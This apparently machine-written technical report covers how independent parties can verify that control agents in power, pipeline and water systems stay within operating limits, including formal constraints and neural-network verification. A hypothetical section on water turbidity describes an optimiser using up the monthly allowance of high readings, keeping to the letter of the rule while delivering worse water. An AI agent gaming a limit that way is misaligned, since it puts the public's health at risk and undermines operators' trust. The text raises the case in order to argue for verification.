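# Independent verification that autonomous control agents respect operating limits in power, pipeline and water systems

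## Control agents in power, pipeline and water systems

A control agent is software that chooses actions for a physical system, such as how much power a battery should release, which valve should open or when a pump should start. Electricity grids, pipelines and water networks have used automatic control for decades, and much of it follows fixed rules that an engineer can read. Newer agents choose actions by solving an optimisation problem, running a trained neural network or querying a language model. Both kinds must respect the plant's operating constraints, which are the physical, legal and procedural limits on how it may run. For example, a transmission line overheats and sags if it carries too much current for too long, a gas pipeline has a maximum pressure, and drinking water must leave the works with enough disinfectant but not too much.

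Independent verification means that a party that neither built nor operates the agent checks it, using evidence that this party can confirm for itself. The evidence requirement matters because a consultant, even one with no stake in the product, confirms little about the agent by signing off the vendor's own test report.

### How control is layered

Several layers of equipment and software, overseen by people, control a grid or a waterworks. The bottom layer is made up of field devices, which are sensors and moving equipment. Local controllers adjust that equipment to bring a voltage, pressure or flow towards its target value, called the set-point. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects measurements over a wide area and sends commands to remote sites. Above it, supervisory optimisation calculates what the set-points should be, and people in a control room watch, approve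 and override. Engineers call the computers, networks and devices in these layers operational technology, or OT.

| Layer | Grid | Pipeline | Water network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators | Transmission control room | Pipeline control room | Water control room |
| Supervisory optimisation | Generator schedules, power flows | Compressor or pump set-points | Pump schedules, tank levels |
| SCADA | Substation readings and commands | Station readings and commands | Pumping-station readings and commands |
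| Local controllers | Voltage regulators | Station pressure controllers | Pump and dosing controllers |
| Field devices | Breakers, transformers, meters | Valves, compressors, pressure sensors | Pumps, valves, chlorine analysers |

Designers keep protection systems separate from control systems so that a faulty controller cannot disable the protection too. A relay opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault. In a process plant, a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators, brings the process to a safe state when the process reaches a limit.

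The French transmission operator RTE sorts the grid's control layers by speed, as Parisot (2025) describes in *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*. Substation protection acts within milliseconds as the last resort for protecting equipment and people. Area control acts within seconds across about ten substations. Central optimisation looks from minutes to days ahead, using a forecast of the whole network, and sends set-points to the area controllers.

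An agent could be used in any of these places, and its position largely determines how much damage a bad decision can do. Operators and local controllers can still catch a poor schedule for tomorrow, but a poor order from an area controller reaches the equipment within seconds, leaving only the protection systems to catch it.

The layers also work together to keep the system within a limit. *Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries* describes an early RTE design in which a local controller sends orders to a battery and to power plants every five seconds. That controller has no forecast. A scheduler above it performs the N-1 analysis, which tests whether the network would survive the loss of any one element, and discharges the battery in advance to make room for expected congestion. A verifier who examined only the local controller would miss the scheduler's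 part in keeping the network within its limits.

The same design uses the gap between a line's permanent rating and its emergency rating, the higher load it can carry for a short time. Fast control is appealing in large part because the operator can load the line more heavily if something will relieve an overload in time. The line's limit then depends on the controller working.

### Three kinds of agent

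RTE's area controller is a mathematical optimiser. It uses model predictive control, which repeats one calculation over and over: measure the present state, predict the next several steps with a model of the network, find the cheapest sequence of actions that keeps every predicted step within limits, carry out the first action, and measure again. In simplified form:

minimise Σ cost(uₜ), subject to xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) and |Fₗ(xₜ)| ≤ Fₗ,max for every line l

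Here x is the state of the network, u the action, f the model and Fₗ the flow on line l. In *Predictive Control for Zonal Congestion Management of a Transmission Network*, the actions are charging or discharging batteries and, if necessary, ordering wind or solar plants to produce less than they could (curtailment).

This is the easiest of the three kinds to verify, because the limit is written in the software as an inequality that anyone with access can read and compare with the rating of the line. However, the model f may not match the real network. If a switch is open but the software takes it to be closed, for example, the predicted flow can be within the limit while the actual flow exceeds it. There may also be times when no action satisfies every inequality at once. Programmers commonly let the software violate some of them at a penalty, and a verifier needs to know which ones it will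 violate first.

A trained neural-network controller contains no such inequality. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives rewards or penalties, so the voltage limit typically influences the network's numerical weights during training but can't be read from them afterward. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes one such agent, Grid Mind, which was trained on many offline simulations and then tested in tens of thousands of scenarios on a standard 14-bus test network, a simulated grid with 14 connection points.

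PJM Interconnection runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, its staff members Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) write that explaining a trained model's output can be impossible because no discrete code produces a deterministic output. Their point about explanation is fair, but a network with frozen weights usually does return the same output for the same input. This makes it possible to test the network millions of times or, if it is small enough, to attempt formal verification, a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated range. An agent that keeps learning after installation does not have this advantage.

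The third kind is a language-model agent that calls tools. It reads text and data, then issues a command to other software, perhaps to run a power-flow study or change a set-point. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator that manages about 90% of the Texas load, reports that language models have little training data from the field, lack safety guardrails, adapt poorly to physical principles, and are probabilistic, which restricts their reliability in critical applications. Nobody can list such an agent's inputs in advance either, since they may include any operator's note or alarm text. However, each tool call is a discrete event, which helps the verifier because other software can log or refuse the call without an explanation of why the model made it.

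### Advisory and closed-loop mode

In advisory mode the agent recommends an action and a person decides whether to carry it out. In closed-loop mode the agent's actions reach the equipment without a person approving each one, although people may still watch and intervene. Finer scales exist, such as the table of proposed autonomy levels in *Characterisation of AI* (2026) from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator. But the two-way split determines what a verifier has to examine, which is the agent in closed-loop mode and the agent together with the person in advisory mode.

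PJM is an example of the advisory choice. During a windstorm in 2022, its control room faced 16 transmission outages and 10 contingencies at once, but its tools and procedures were suited to one contingency and one constraint at a time. A later research project combined optimisation with machine learning to calculate how much load to disconnect and propose which local feeders to cut. Walter and colleagues report that the tests succeeded, but that an internal discussion concluded an operator would have to verify each plan before PJM issued it.

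How much protection advisory mode offers depends on whether the operator has time to think. According to the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026), the number of instructions that Britain's electricity control room issued to balance the system rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000. It also raises the possibility that an operator could be formally responsible for network security but unable to meaningfully scrutinise an AI system that processes thousands of variables per second. Such a system may be advisory in name but work in practice as closed-loop control with a delay, so a verifier would want to know how often operators reject recommendations and whether they reject the right ones.

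### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

The clearest closed-loop case on a grid is RTE's controller, NAZA. RTE wants it for economic reasons, because building less high-voltage line means curtailing wind and solar output more often and deciding where and when to do so. RTE (2025), in a planning document from that March, said it was deploying automatic controllers that curtail output across a whole zone. Parisot, presenting the system that October, called it zonal and closed-loop. Japan has a similar system. *Projects for digital flexibilities to optimize the existing and future physical infrastructure* (2026) describes both systems as curtailing renewable production automatically, and adds that RTE has tested battery-based congestion management within NAZA. Because these accounts come from the companies and engineers involved, they are good evidence of what the controller does but weaker evidence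 of how well it keeps to its limits.

NAZA is an optimiser, and operators seem much more cautious with learned models. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's electricity control room, has been developing an "Advanced Scheduling Adviser". NESO's *Volta* page dates the £1 million project from May 2025 to February 2026. Staff schedule generating units from a day to four hours ahead, using a largely manual 47-step analysis. According to NESO's *NIA Project Registration and PEA Document*, the project aims to find out whether an AI tool could recommend and test scenarios for that schedule, so the tool is advisory by design. The roadmap in NESO's *Volta programme* also includes a shadowing period, in which a tool runs alongside the control room without directing it.

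ERCOT is further still from autonomous control. In August 2025 it said it had deployed machine learning to forecast battery charge levels and large flexible loads, and was developing a detector for pricing anomalies. It listed faster power-flow optimisation only as a potential use.

Language models are used in the control room to read and explain information. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an alarm assistant for operators that runs on a local AI model, and AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes a US national laboratory and Amazon Web Services trying out decision aids in a test control centre. Both present information to a person. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US energy department's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

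This roughly fits the judgement of Lucy Yu, the British government's AI Champion for Clean Energy. Her *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026), published in June, said that operators worldwide were interested in automatic execution of grid functions within defined parameters, but that it was neither mature nor commonplace anywhere. NAZA may be more mature than this suggests, but it does not show that such systems are commonplace. Yu's survey, with around 80 responses, found that control and operation of the grid was among the most prominent current uses of AI. The summary of that finding does not separate advice from closed-loop control, so it does not show how much equipment agents already control directly.

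Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that Aramco and the control-system maker Yokogawa commissioned several reinforcement-learning agents on a unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa trained the agents on a plant simulator, introduced them one subsection at a time, and left the existing safety and interlock functions in place. The companies claim savings of 10–15% in steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gases), and about 5% in power. These are preliminary company figures in the trade press, and they measure efficiency rather than compliance with operating limits. A verifier would need to know how often the unit approached a limit and how often an interlock had to act. The article also credits the agents with adapting to situations outside their training, a claim that needs independent testing.

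Success at Fadhili is poor evidence that agents can run pipelines or water systems, because Fadhili is a processing plant and its agents work on one unit at one site. A pipeline operator coordinates compressors or pumps across long distances, and pressure changes take time to travel. A water company schedules pumps according to tank levels and electricity prices while the water ages in the mains.

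### Who regulates these systems

Several regulators share oversight of these systems. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and oversees mandatory reliability standards for the bulk power system. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the standards, published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in 2024. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) regulates pipeline safety, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) regulates pipeline security. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national drinking-water standards, which most states enforce themselves. In Britain, Ofgem regulates the energy markets and networks. Its *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) cites the need for clear accountability and proportionate assurance. The Drinking Water Inspectorate oversees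 water quality in England and Wales. EU member states have their own national authorities, such as the French energy regulator CRE, which reviewed RTE's network development plan and sent the company a list of changes to make (CRE, 2026). Cybersecurity agencies cover all of these sectors, and a group of them issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology in 2025.

### Three questions that need separate answers

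"Is the agent safe?" runs together three questions. Did the agent stay within the limits? Will it? And could anyone outside the company tell?

Recorded currents, pressures and chlorine levels, compared with the limits in force at the time, show whether the system stayed within them. A year of readings within the limits may be due to the agent, or to interlocks that overrode it and operators who stepped in. The record therefore has to include the agent's actions as well as the readings.

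A claim that a control agent will respect its operating limits is about conditions that have not happened yet. Any proof or test supports that claim only over an input domain, the range of operating conditions that the proof or test covers. A controller that acts every five seconds makes about 6.3 million decisions a year, but most of them are made in ordinary conditions and barely differ from one another. A year without violations is therefore limited evidence, since it may not include a rare event such as a storm with 16 lines out.

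Other agents can also change the conditions an agent operates in. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which overall grid performance began to decline as more operators acquired AI, because those without it struggled to respond to unexpected moves. This is a simulated result from a working paper, not an observed failure, but it gives a reason to doubt that testing each agent alone would be enough.

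The company's engineers might have good answers to both questions, but everyone else has to take their word for it. The operator keeps the logs on its own servers, the model may belong to a vendor, and outsiders can see only part of the physical result. A customer with a voltmeter can check the voltage at a wall socket, but measuring the pressure inside a buried gas main requires the company's instruments or its permission to install others.

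## Writing operating constraints so that compliance can be tested

A verifier can check a control agent only against constraints precise enough for two people with the same record to reach the same verdict. For example, the constraint should be "never exceed 70 bar" rather than "keep the pressure safe." Grids, pipelines and waterworks already have many precise limits, most of which fall into five types. The type determines what evidence a verifier needs. Some of the water examples use NTU, a unit of turbidity (cloudiness).

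| Type | What it requires | Example | What settles compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous | Every reading stays within the limit | Filtered water never above 1 NTU | Any single reading |
| Time-limited | No excursion lasts too long | Disinfectant below 0.2 mg/l for at most 4 hours | A continuous, timed record |
| Statistical | Enough readings stay within the limit | 95% of a month's readings at or below 0.3 NTU | The whole month's readings |
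| Contingent | The system would survive a given failure | Loss of any one transmission line | A calculation with a network model |
| Procedural | Someone acts, asks or reports in a set way | Assess the grid at least every 30 minutes | Logs and dated documents |

### Limits with and without a clock

The maximum pressure of a gas pipeline is an instantaneous limit. US federal regulations prohibit operating a segment of steel or plastic pipe above its maximum pressure (*Maximum allowable operating pressure*, in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online text of its regulations). Each segment's maximum is generally the lowest of several values, including the design pressure of its weakest element.

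Pipelines that carry oil and other hazardous liquids may exceed their operating pressure limit during a surge, such as the pressure wave caused by a valve closing quickly. FindLaw's *Maximum operating pressure* gives the legal cap on surges as 110% of the operating limit, so a line with a limit of 70 bar may reach 77 bar.

Time-limited constraints allow an excursion but restrict how long it lasts. Under eCFR's *Filtration and Disinfection*, the disinfectant level in water entering the distribution network must not stay below 0.2 mg/l for more than four hours in US systems that draw on surface water. Mains also need a minimum pressure, because a main that loses pressure can draw in contaminated groundwater through its leaks. In the United States, state rules generally set this minimum, often at 20 psi (about 1.4 bar).

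The grid's flow and voltage limits also depend on time. NERC's *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon* (FAC-011-4) contains no figures in amps or volts, because equipment owners supply the ratings and the reliability coordinator, which oversees a wide area of the grid, writes the method for using them. The flow on a line must stay within its normal rating, except that it may rise as far as the emergency rating only if operators could bring it back within the time for which that rating holds. For example, a line with a normal rating of 100 MW may be within its limits at 110 MW when a charged battery is available to reduce the flow, but outside them when the battery is unavailable. Voltage limits work the same way, with normal and emergency values for nearly every station. The lower limit may not be below the voltage at which automatic relays start to disconnect customers.

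NERC calls all of these system operating limits. Some are also interconnection reliability operating limits (IROLs), because exceeding them could cause cascading outages over a wide area. NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) forbids a transmission operator to exceed an IROL for longer than that limit's maximum time, Tv, which NERC's glossary caps at 30 minutes.

A similar rule applies to the balance between supply and demand. A balancing authority, the body that matches generation to demand in one area, tracks its area control error (ACE), roughly the power its area is over- or under-supplying, adjusted for frequency. A balancing authority violates NERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance* (BAL-001-2) if its ACE exceeds the limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes.

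These grid standards were still current in the autumn of 2026. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a briefing from the body that enforces NERC standards in Texas, shows a successor to FAC-011-4 at the ballot stage in August. Its list of future standards includes no replacement for the other two.

### Limits on averages and on failures that have not happened

A statistical limit tolerates a share of bad readings or lets good ones offset them. BAL-001-2 also requires a score called CPS1 to reach at least 100% over every 12 months:

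CPS1 = (2 − CF) × 100%

For each minute, the balancing authority divides its ACE by the area's expected response to frequency and multiplies the result by the frequency error. CF is the 12-month average of this product, divided by the square of a target (0.018 Hz for the eastern North American grid). The product is positive when the area pushes frequency further off schedule and negative when the area helps correct it. Helpful minutes can therefore offset some harmful ones in the 12-month average.

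Contingent constraints concern failures that have not happened. The main one on a grid is N-1, which requires the system to stay within its limits after losing any one element. Suppose two identical parallel lines each carry 70 MW and have an emergency rating of 120 MW. Both meters show a comfortable reading, but if one line trips, the other has to carry all 140 MW. The system is breaking N-1 before anything has gone wrong. In symbols, the constraint on flows is:

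|Fₗᶜ(x)| ≤ Eₗ for every remaining line l and every contingency c on the list

Here Fₗᶜ(x) is the flow that a model predicts on line l if contingency c occurs when the system is in state x, and Eₗ is the line's emergency rating. Under FAC-011-4, the list of contingencies includes the loss of any generator, transmission circuit, transformer, shunt device (equipment that supports voltage) or single pole of a direct-current link. Reliability coordinators may add simultaneous failures of several elements. The test for these added contingencies is looser, because a line may exceed its rating as long as the grid does not become unstable, suffer cascading failures or break apart.

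To check whether an agent respects N-1, the verifier needs the network model, the contingency list and the ratings in force at the time, as well as measurements. TOP-001-6 requires an assessment of the grid at least every 30 minutes. An agent that acts every five seconds, like the controller in RTE's early battery design, makes up to 360 decisions between assessments. Any of them could leave the grid one failure away from an overload, and this could go undetected until the next assessment.

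NERC standard PRC-029-1, which took effect on 1 October 2026, requires wind, solar and battery plants to stay connected through voltage and frequency disturbances. It calls for evidence from both models and the field. Coyne separates evidence about a plant's design, such as simulations and control settings, from recordings of what the plant did in actual disturbances. The recordings are stronger evidence, but they are available only after a disturbance happens.

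Procedural constraints apply to what an operator does rather than to meter readings. A transmission operator that finds a limit has been exceeded must start its plan for correcting the problem. Under eCFR's *Enhanced Filtration and Disinfection*, many larger US waterworks must consult the state before they change the disinfectant or where they add it. An agent could keep every chlorine reading within its limit and still break this rule by switching to another dosing point without consulting the state.

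### From a limit to a formula

Software can test a constraint once someone has turned it into a formula over measured signals. A common notation is signal temporal logic (STL), which the computer scientists Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004. It starts from simple comparisons, such as p ≤ 70, where p is a pressure in bar. It joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for time. "Always" means at every moment of the period, and "eventually within 3 minutes" means at some moment between now and 3 minutes from now. The disinfectant rule becomes:

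always (eventually within 4 hours (residual ≥ 0.2 mg/l))

The formula is false if the residual stays too low for more than four hours, because there is then a moment with no adequate reading in the four hours that follow.

STL also gives a number, the robustness value, for the margin by which a record keeps or breaks a rule. It is positive if the record keeps the rule and negative if the record breaks it. The calculation works from the inside of the formula outwards:

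- For p ≤ c, the robustness at time t is c − p(t).
- For "A and B" it is the smaller of the two values, and for "A or B" the larger.
- For "always A" it is the smallest value of A over the period.
- For "eventually A" it is the largest value of A within the window.

Take a liquid pipeline with an operating limit of 70 bar and a surge ceiling of 77 bar, and suppose a valve closure produces this record:

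| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure p (bar) | 68 | 69 | 72 | 75 | 73 | 69 | 68 | 68 |
| 77 − p | 9 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 70 − p | 2 | 1 | −2 | −5 | −3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

For "always p ≤ 77", the robustness is the smallest number in the third row, 2 bar, so the surge pressure peaked 2 bar below the limit.

The operating limit is harder to write. Pressure may pass 70 bar during a surge, but the surge rule gives no duration, so whoever writes the formula has to choose one. If they choose "always (eventually within 3 minutes, p ≤ 70)", the window starting at minute 2 contains −2, −5, −3 and 1, and the largest is 1. No other starting minute with a full window gives a smaller value, so the robustness is 1 bar and the record passes. With a 2-minute window, the values from minute 2 are −2, −5 and −3. The largest is −2, so the same record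 fails by 2 bar. Choosing the window amounts to interpreting the law, so a verifier shouldn't leave the choice to the vendor.

The robustness value depends only on the single worst moment, so one near miss and a hundred near misses can give the same number. It measures the margin in bar, not minutes, so a pressure that returns to normal just before the deadline can score as well as one that returns at once. It is calculated from recorded readings, so it misses a surge that falls between two of them. Basic STL also cannot express a count. For a rule about 95% of readings, software must first keep a running count of the high ones, and the formula then limits that count.

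How compliance is calculated can matter as much as the limit itself. Under BAL-001-2, if fewer than half of a minute's frequency samples are valid, the calculation excludes that minute and restarts the 30-minute count. An area could exceed its limit for 30 minutes, lose its data for one minute and exceed the limit for another 30, and the calculation would show no violation. Excluding bad data is reasonable, but a verifier would want to know how often these gaps occur and whether the agent can influence them.

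### Would an agent use the turbidity allowance?

US waterworks that filter surface water by the usual methods must keep turbidity at or below 0.3 NTU in at least 95% of each month's readings. eCFR gives this limit for systems serving 10,000 people or more, along with a ceiling of 1 NTU for every reading. The eCFR rule for smaller systems has the same 0.3 NTU figure. Readings every four hours add up to 180 in a 30-day month, so nine of them, or 5%, may exceed 0.3 NTU. If those nine came in a row, they would represent about 36 hours of water above 0.3 NTU.

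An agent that minimises chemical cost would face roughly this problem:

minimise Σ cost(dₖ), subject to Tₖ ≤ 1 for every reading k, and Tₖ > 0.3 for at most nine readings

Here d is the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes particles clump together so that the filters catch them, and T is the turbidity of the filtered water. If a smaller dose saves money but lets turbidity rise above 0.3 NTU, an optimiser that solves this problem exactly will use the nine readings allowed above that limit when they lower the month's bill most. That is probably when the river is dirtiest and treatment is most expensive, which may also be when the raw water carries the most parasites.

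A more cautious agent would keep some of the allowance in reserve in case its forecast is wrong. But the unused allowance doesn't carry over to the next month, so the reserve becomes less useful as the month ends. With nine allowed exceedances left and 36 hours to go, every remaining reading could exceed 0.3 NTU without breaking the monthly rule. A trained neural network might also learn to use up the allowance if its training rewarded cheap treatment and penalised only violations of the monthly rule.

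This appears to comply with the text of the regulation. The regulation's aim is treatment that reliably removes at least 99% of the parasite *Cryptosporidium*, but a system counts as meeting that aim if it meets the filtration and disinfection requirements. The turbidity limit applies equally to a reading that rose despite the operator's efforts and one that an agent chose to allow.

Other parts of the rule would catch some of this behaviour. Waterworks must also record the turbidity of each filter every 15 minutes. They must file a report after two consecutive readings above 1 NTU, and the state or a third party it approves must evaluate the plant if readings above 2 NTU recur in two consecutive months. But an agent could hold every filter at 0.9 NTU for a day without reaching either level. A lower threshold of 0.5 NTU applies only four hours after a filter returns to service from cleaning.

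Plants run by people seem to leave much more room below the legal limit. Hach, which sells turbidity meters, puts the typical target for each filter at about 0.05 NTU or better, but this is a vendor's description of its customers, not a survey. If the figure is roughly right, a plant that replaced its staff's habits with an agent aiming for the legal limit could remain compliant while delivering worse water.

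Grid regulators have dropped one statistical limit that often encouraged the wrong control action. The previous version of NERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance*, BAL-001-1, contained a rule called CPS2, which required the ten-minute average of ACE to stay within a bound in 90% of periods. In a 30-day month with complete data, that allowed 432 violations, or 72 hours. NERC's *BAL-001-2 Background Document* (2013) explains that CPS2 took no account of frequency and often required a balancing authority to move its ACE in the direction that made frequency worse. People following CPS2 could notice this and use their judgement, but an agent that optimised only the CPS2 score would have made frequency worse in those cases.

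A waterworks could add a constraint that the agent may never choose a dose for which it predicts turbidity above 0.3 NTU. The allowance of nine readings would then cover only high turbidity that the agent had not predicted. A verifier could test compliance by comparing the predictions the agent made at the time with the limit, provided that the agent makes predictions and someone records them.

### What is hard to write down

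A rule can be ambiguous even when it states a number. An earlier NERC standard, IRO-005-1, gave operators 30 minutes to correct an IROL exceedance, and FERC's *Order Granting Clarification* (2008) describes two ways to read it. Under the first, operators could exceed the limit in normal operation as long as they corrected the problem within 30 minutes, which could leave the grid one failure away from a cascade. Under the second, they had the 30 minutes only after a failure had occurred, so the grid was normally two failures away from a cascade.

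The current wording in TOP-001-6 still limits only how long each excursion lasts. An agent that earned more by moving more power could stay over an IROL until just before Tv ran out, dip below it and go over again without violating that wording. Doing so would violate the intent of the separate duty to start correcting every exceedance, so a verifier would need to write both duties into the test.

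Operators also follow unwritten practices, which are hard to recover from logs. An operator may keep a tank fuller than the schedule requires before a hot weekend, or avoid starting two old pumps together because they once tripped a breaker. Logs record what the operator did but seldom why, so an engineer inferring limits from them can mistake a habit for a limit or miss a limit that mattered only once in ten years.

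Limits that change are easier to write than they look, so long as the inputs are measurable. A power line can carry more current in cold, windy weather, and a formula can replace its fixed rating with a function of temperature and wind. BAL-001-2 already has a limit that moves every minute. When frequency is low, ACE may not fall below:

BAAL = −10B × (FTL − Fₛ)² / (F − Fₛ)

B is the area's frequency bias setting (its expected response to frequency), F is the measured frequency, Fₛ is the scheduled frequency, and FTL is a trigger level, which is 59.946 Hz in the eastern grid when the schedule is 60 Hz. The allowed shortfall shrinks as frequency falls and the grid needs more help. For an area with B = −100 MW per 0.1 Hz, the limit is 108 MW at 59.973 Hz and 54 MW at 59.946 Hz.

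Network layout is a harder case. NERC's definition of system operating limits, given in Texas RE's *2024 SOL Standards* (2023), ties them to "specified System configurations". Engineers calculate many stability limits in advance for the configurations they expect, but in a network of 1,000 elements, 499,500 different pairs could be out of service. During a storm like PJM's in 2022, with 16 outages at once, there may be no precalculated limit for the resulting configuration. A careful specification would state what the agent must do in that case, because an agent that keeps using the last valid limit may be following one that no longer applies.

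Constraints can also conflict. TOP-001-6 requires a generator operator to follow a transmission operator's instruction unless the action is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. This sets an order of priority, but someone must still judge whether running a machine hot for ten minutes would violate an equipment requirement. FAC-011-4 sets a clearer order. When operators plan for a failure, they may count on manually disconnecting customers only after they have made every other available adjustment.

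A waterworks that doesn't filter its water must either have backup disinfection equipment or shut off delivery automatically when disinfectant falls below 0.2 mg/l. Under the eCFR text, if the state finds that automatic shut-off would interfere with fire protection or cause an unreasonable risk to health, the waterworks must have the backup equipment. Officials therefore resolve the conflict between safe drinking water and water for firefighting in advance, so neither an operator nor an agent has to resolve it during a fire.

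### Leaving judgement to people or writing it down

The case for leaving such matters to people is that they can respond to things no one listed. Every written limit leaves something out, and an optimiser can exploit the omission, as the turbidity example shows. In an emergency, someone may have to decide which neighbourhood loses power or water. It is reasonable to want an accountable person to make that choice, and a precise formula can obscure how contestable the choice is.

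One reason to write down operating limits and their order of priority is that nobody can independently verify a limit that exists only in an operator's head. Another is that operators disagree with one another, and a person who has seconds to decide may not exercise much judgement. The most important reason is that an optimiser's penalties rank its constraints even when the specification doesn't. The programmer who sets those penalties therefore chooses the order if the company hasn't, perhaps without noticing.

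That last argument seems decisive for closed-loop agents, at least for the order of priorities and the boundary of the agent's authority. It doesn't require a formula for every judgement. Generator owners in North America, for example, may declare that some condition prevents them from protecting a unit against freezing. EOP-012-3, in force since October 2025, requires them to check such declarations against written criteria and submit them to the enforcement authority, as Coyne sets out. The owner still exercises judgement, but an outsider can examine the result.

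A similar arrangement could work for a control agent. The specification would list and rank the hard limits, and require the agent to call an operator and move to a stated fallback whenever no available action satisfies them all. People would still make the difficult decisions, and a verifier could test whether the handover happens within a set time. The fallback needs as much thought as the limits, because freezing every set-point may be harmless in a water network with full tanks but dangerous on a power line already running at its emergency rating.

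## Proving limits for a trained controller before it is used

Once an operating constraint is written as a formula, a verifier can try to prove that a trained controller will respect it. Such a proof covers every case in the verifier's input domain, including cases nobody thought to simulate.

The verifier starts by fixing the input domain, such as every combination of demands between 60% and 100% of their nominal values. The next step is to write the network as mathematical constraints, together with any physical equations that turn its output into a voltage or a flow. A solver then searches the domain for the input that breaks the limit by the most. If a quantity c must stay between cₘᵢₙ and cₘₐₓ, its worst-case violation is:

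ν = max over all x in X of max(c(x) − cₘₐₓ, cₘᵢₙ − c(x), 0)

Here X is the input domain, x is one input, and c(x) is the value that results from the network's output. If ν is 0, the network stays within the limit everywhere in X. If ν is 2 MW, the largest violation in X is 2 MW.

### A two-neuron example

Many networks consist of ReLU units (rectified linear units). Each one calculates a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs h = max(0, z), which is a straight line on either side of a bend at zero. Mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, handles the bend with a switch b that is either 0 or 1. If z ranges from l (below zero) to u (above zero) over the input domain, four inequalities reproduce the unit exactly:

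h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·b, h ≤ z − l·(1 − b)

When b = 0, the constraints force h to be 0 and allow only inputs with z ≤ 0. When b = 1, they force h to equal z and allow only inputs with z ≥ 0.

Suppose a small controller sets a generator's output y according to demand d, both in MW, with d between 60 and 100:

h₁ = max(0, d − 70)

h₂ = max(0, d − 90)

y = 50 + h₁ − 2h₂

The first sum ranges from −10 to 30 and the second from −30 to 10, so each unit needs a switch. The four settings of the two switches cover the whole domain:

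| b₁ | b₂ | Demand (MW) | Output y (MW) | Highest y (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 to 70 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 70 to 90 | d − 20 | 70 |
| 1 | 1 | 90 to 100 | 160 − d | 70 |
| 0 | 1 | None possible | – | – |

The highest output is 70 MW, at a demand of 90 MW. The worst-case violation is therefore 2 MW if the limit is 68 MW and zero if the limit is 72 MW. A tester who tried only demands of 60, 70, 80 and 100 MW would have seen no output above 60 MW and passed the controller on either limit.

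Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) used this encoding in *Learning Optimal Power Flow* to calculate worst-case violations for neural networks that choose generator outputs. In 18 of 35 evaluations, the worst generator violation occurred at the slack generator, which makes up the difference between the neural network's predicted generation and actual demand. An exact search can thus show where a controller's worst violation occurs, as well as whether the controller stays within its limits.

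The number of possible switch settings doubles with each unit, so two units have four and 750 units have 2⁷⁵⁰. Solvers can rule out most of these without trying them, but the time needed can still grow very quickly. Power equations make the problem harder because they multiply voltages by currents, which leaves it nonlinear even after every switch is set.

### Bound propagation

A faster approach is to calculate a limit that the output cannot exceed, even if that limit is somewhat too high. CROWN, a method for doing this, encloses each bend between two straight lines:

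αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The method works backwards from the output, combining the lines for all the units into one straight-line bound on the whole network. A straight line over a range is always highest at one end, so a formula gives the maximum without a search.

In the example, an upper bound on y needs the upper line for h₁ and the lower line for h₂, because h₂ enters with a minus sign:

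y ≤ 50 + 0.75(d − 60) − 2α(d − 90)

With α = 0, the right-hand side reaches 80 MW at d = 100. This bound is valid but loose, since the real maximum is 70 MW. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slope α to tighten the bound, and with α = 0.375 the line is flat at 72.5 MW.

That still doesn't prove a limit of 72 MW. Another refinement, β-CROWN, splits the problem at a bend and bounds each part separately, a method called branch-and-bound. Splitting at d = 90 is enough here. Below 90 MW, h₂ is zero and the new line for h₁ gives y ≤ 70. Above 90 MW, both units are on and y = 160 − d, which is also at most 70. GenBaB extends the splitting to curved functions such as the quadratic equations of power flow.

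These methods scale better mainly because each bound takes little computation. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain that one bounding pass takes about as long as the backward pass that training software uses to calculate gradients. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of subdomains at once, discard those where even a loose bound is enough, and split only the rest.

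The software that combines these refinements returns one of three answers. "Verified" means it has proved the property for the whole domain, as it could for the 72 MW limit. "Falsified" means it has found an input that breaks the limit, such as d = 90 when the limit is 68 MW. "Unknown" usually means time ran out. If the calculation had stopped at 72.5 MW, the answer for the 72 MW limit would have been "unknown" even though the controller complies.

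An outsider can confirm a "falsified" result by running the network once on the input reported to break the limit. A "verified" result is harder to confirm because the outsider has to repeat the calculation or trust whoever did it. An "unknown" result is not evidence of danger, but it leaves the vendor without proof that the controller stays within the limit.

### Networks that imitate optimal power flow

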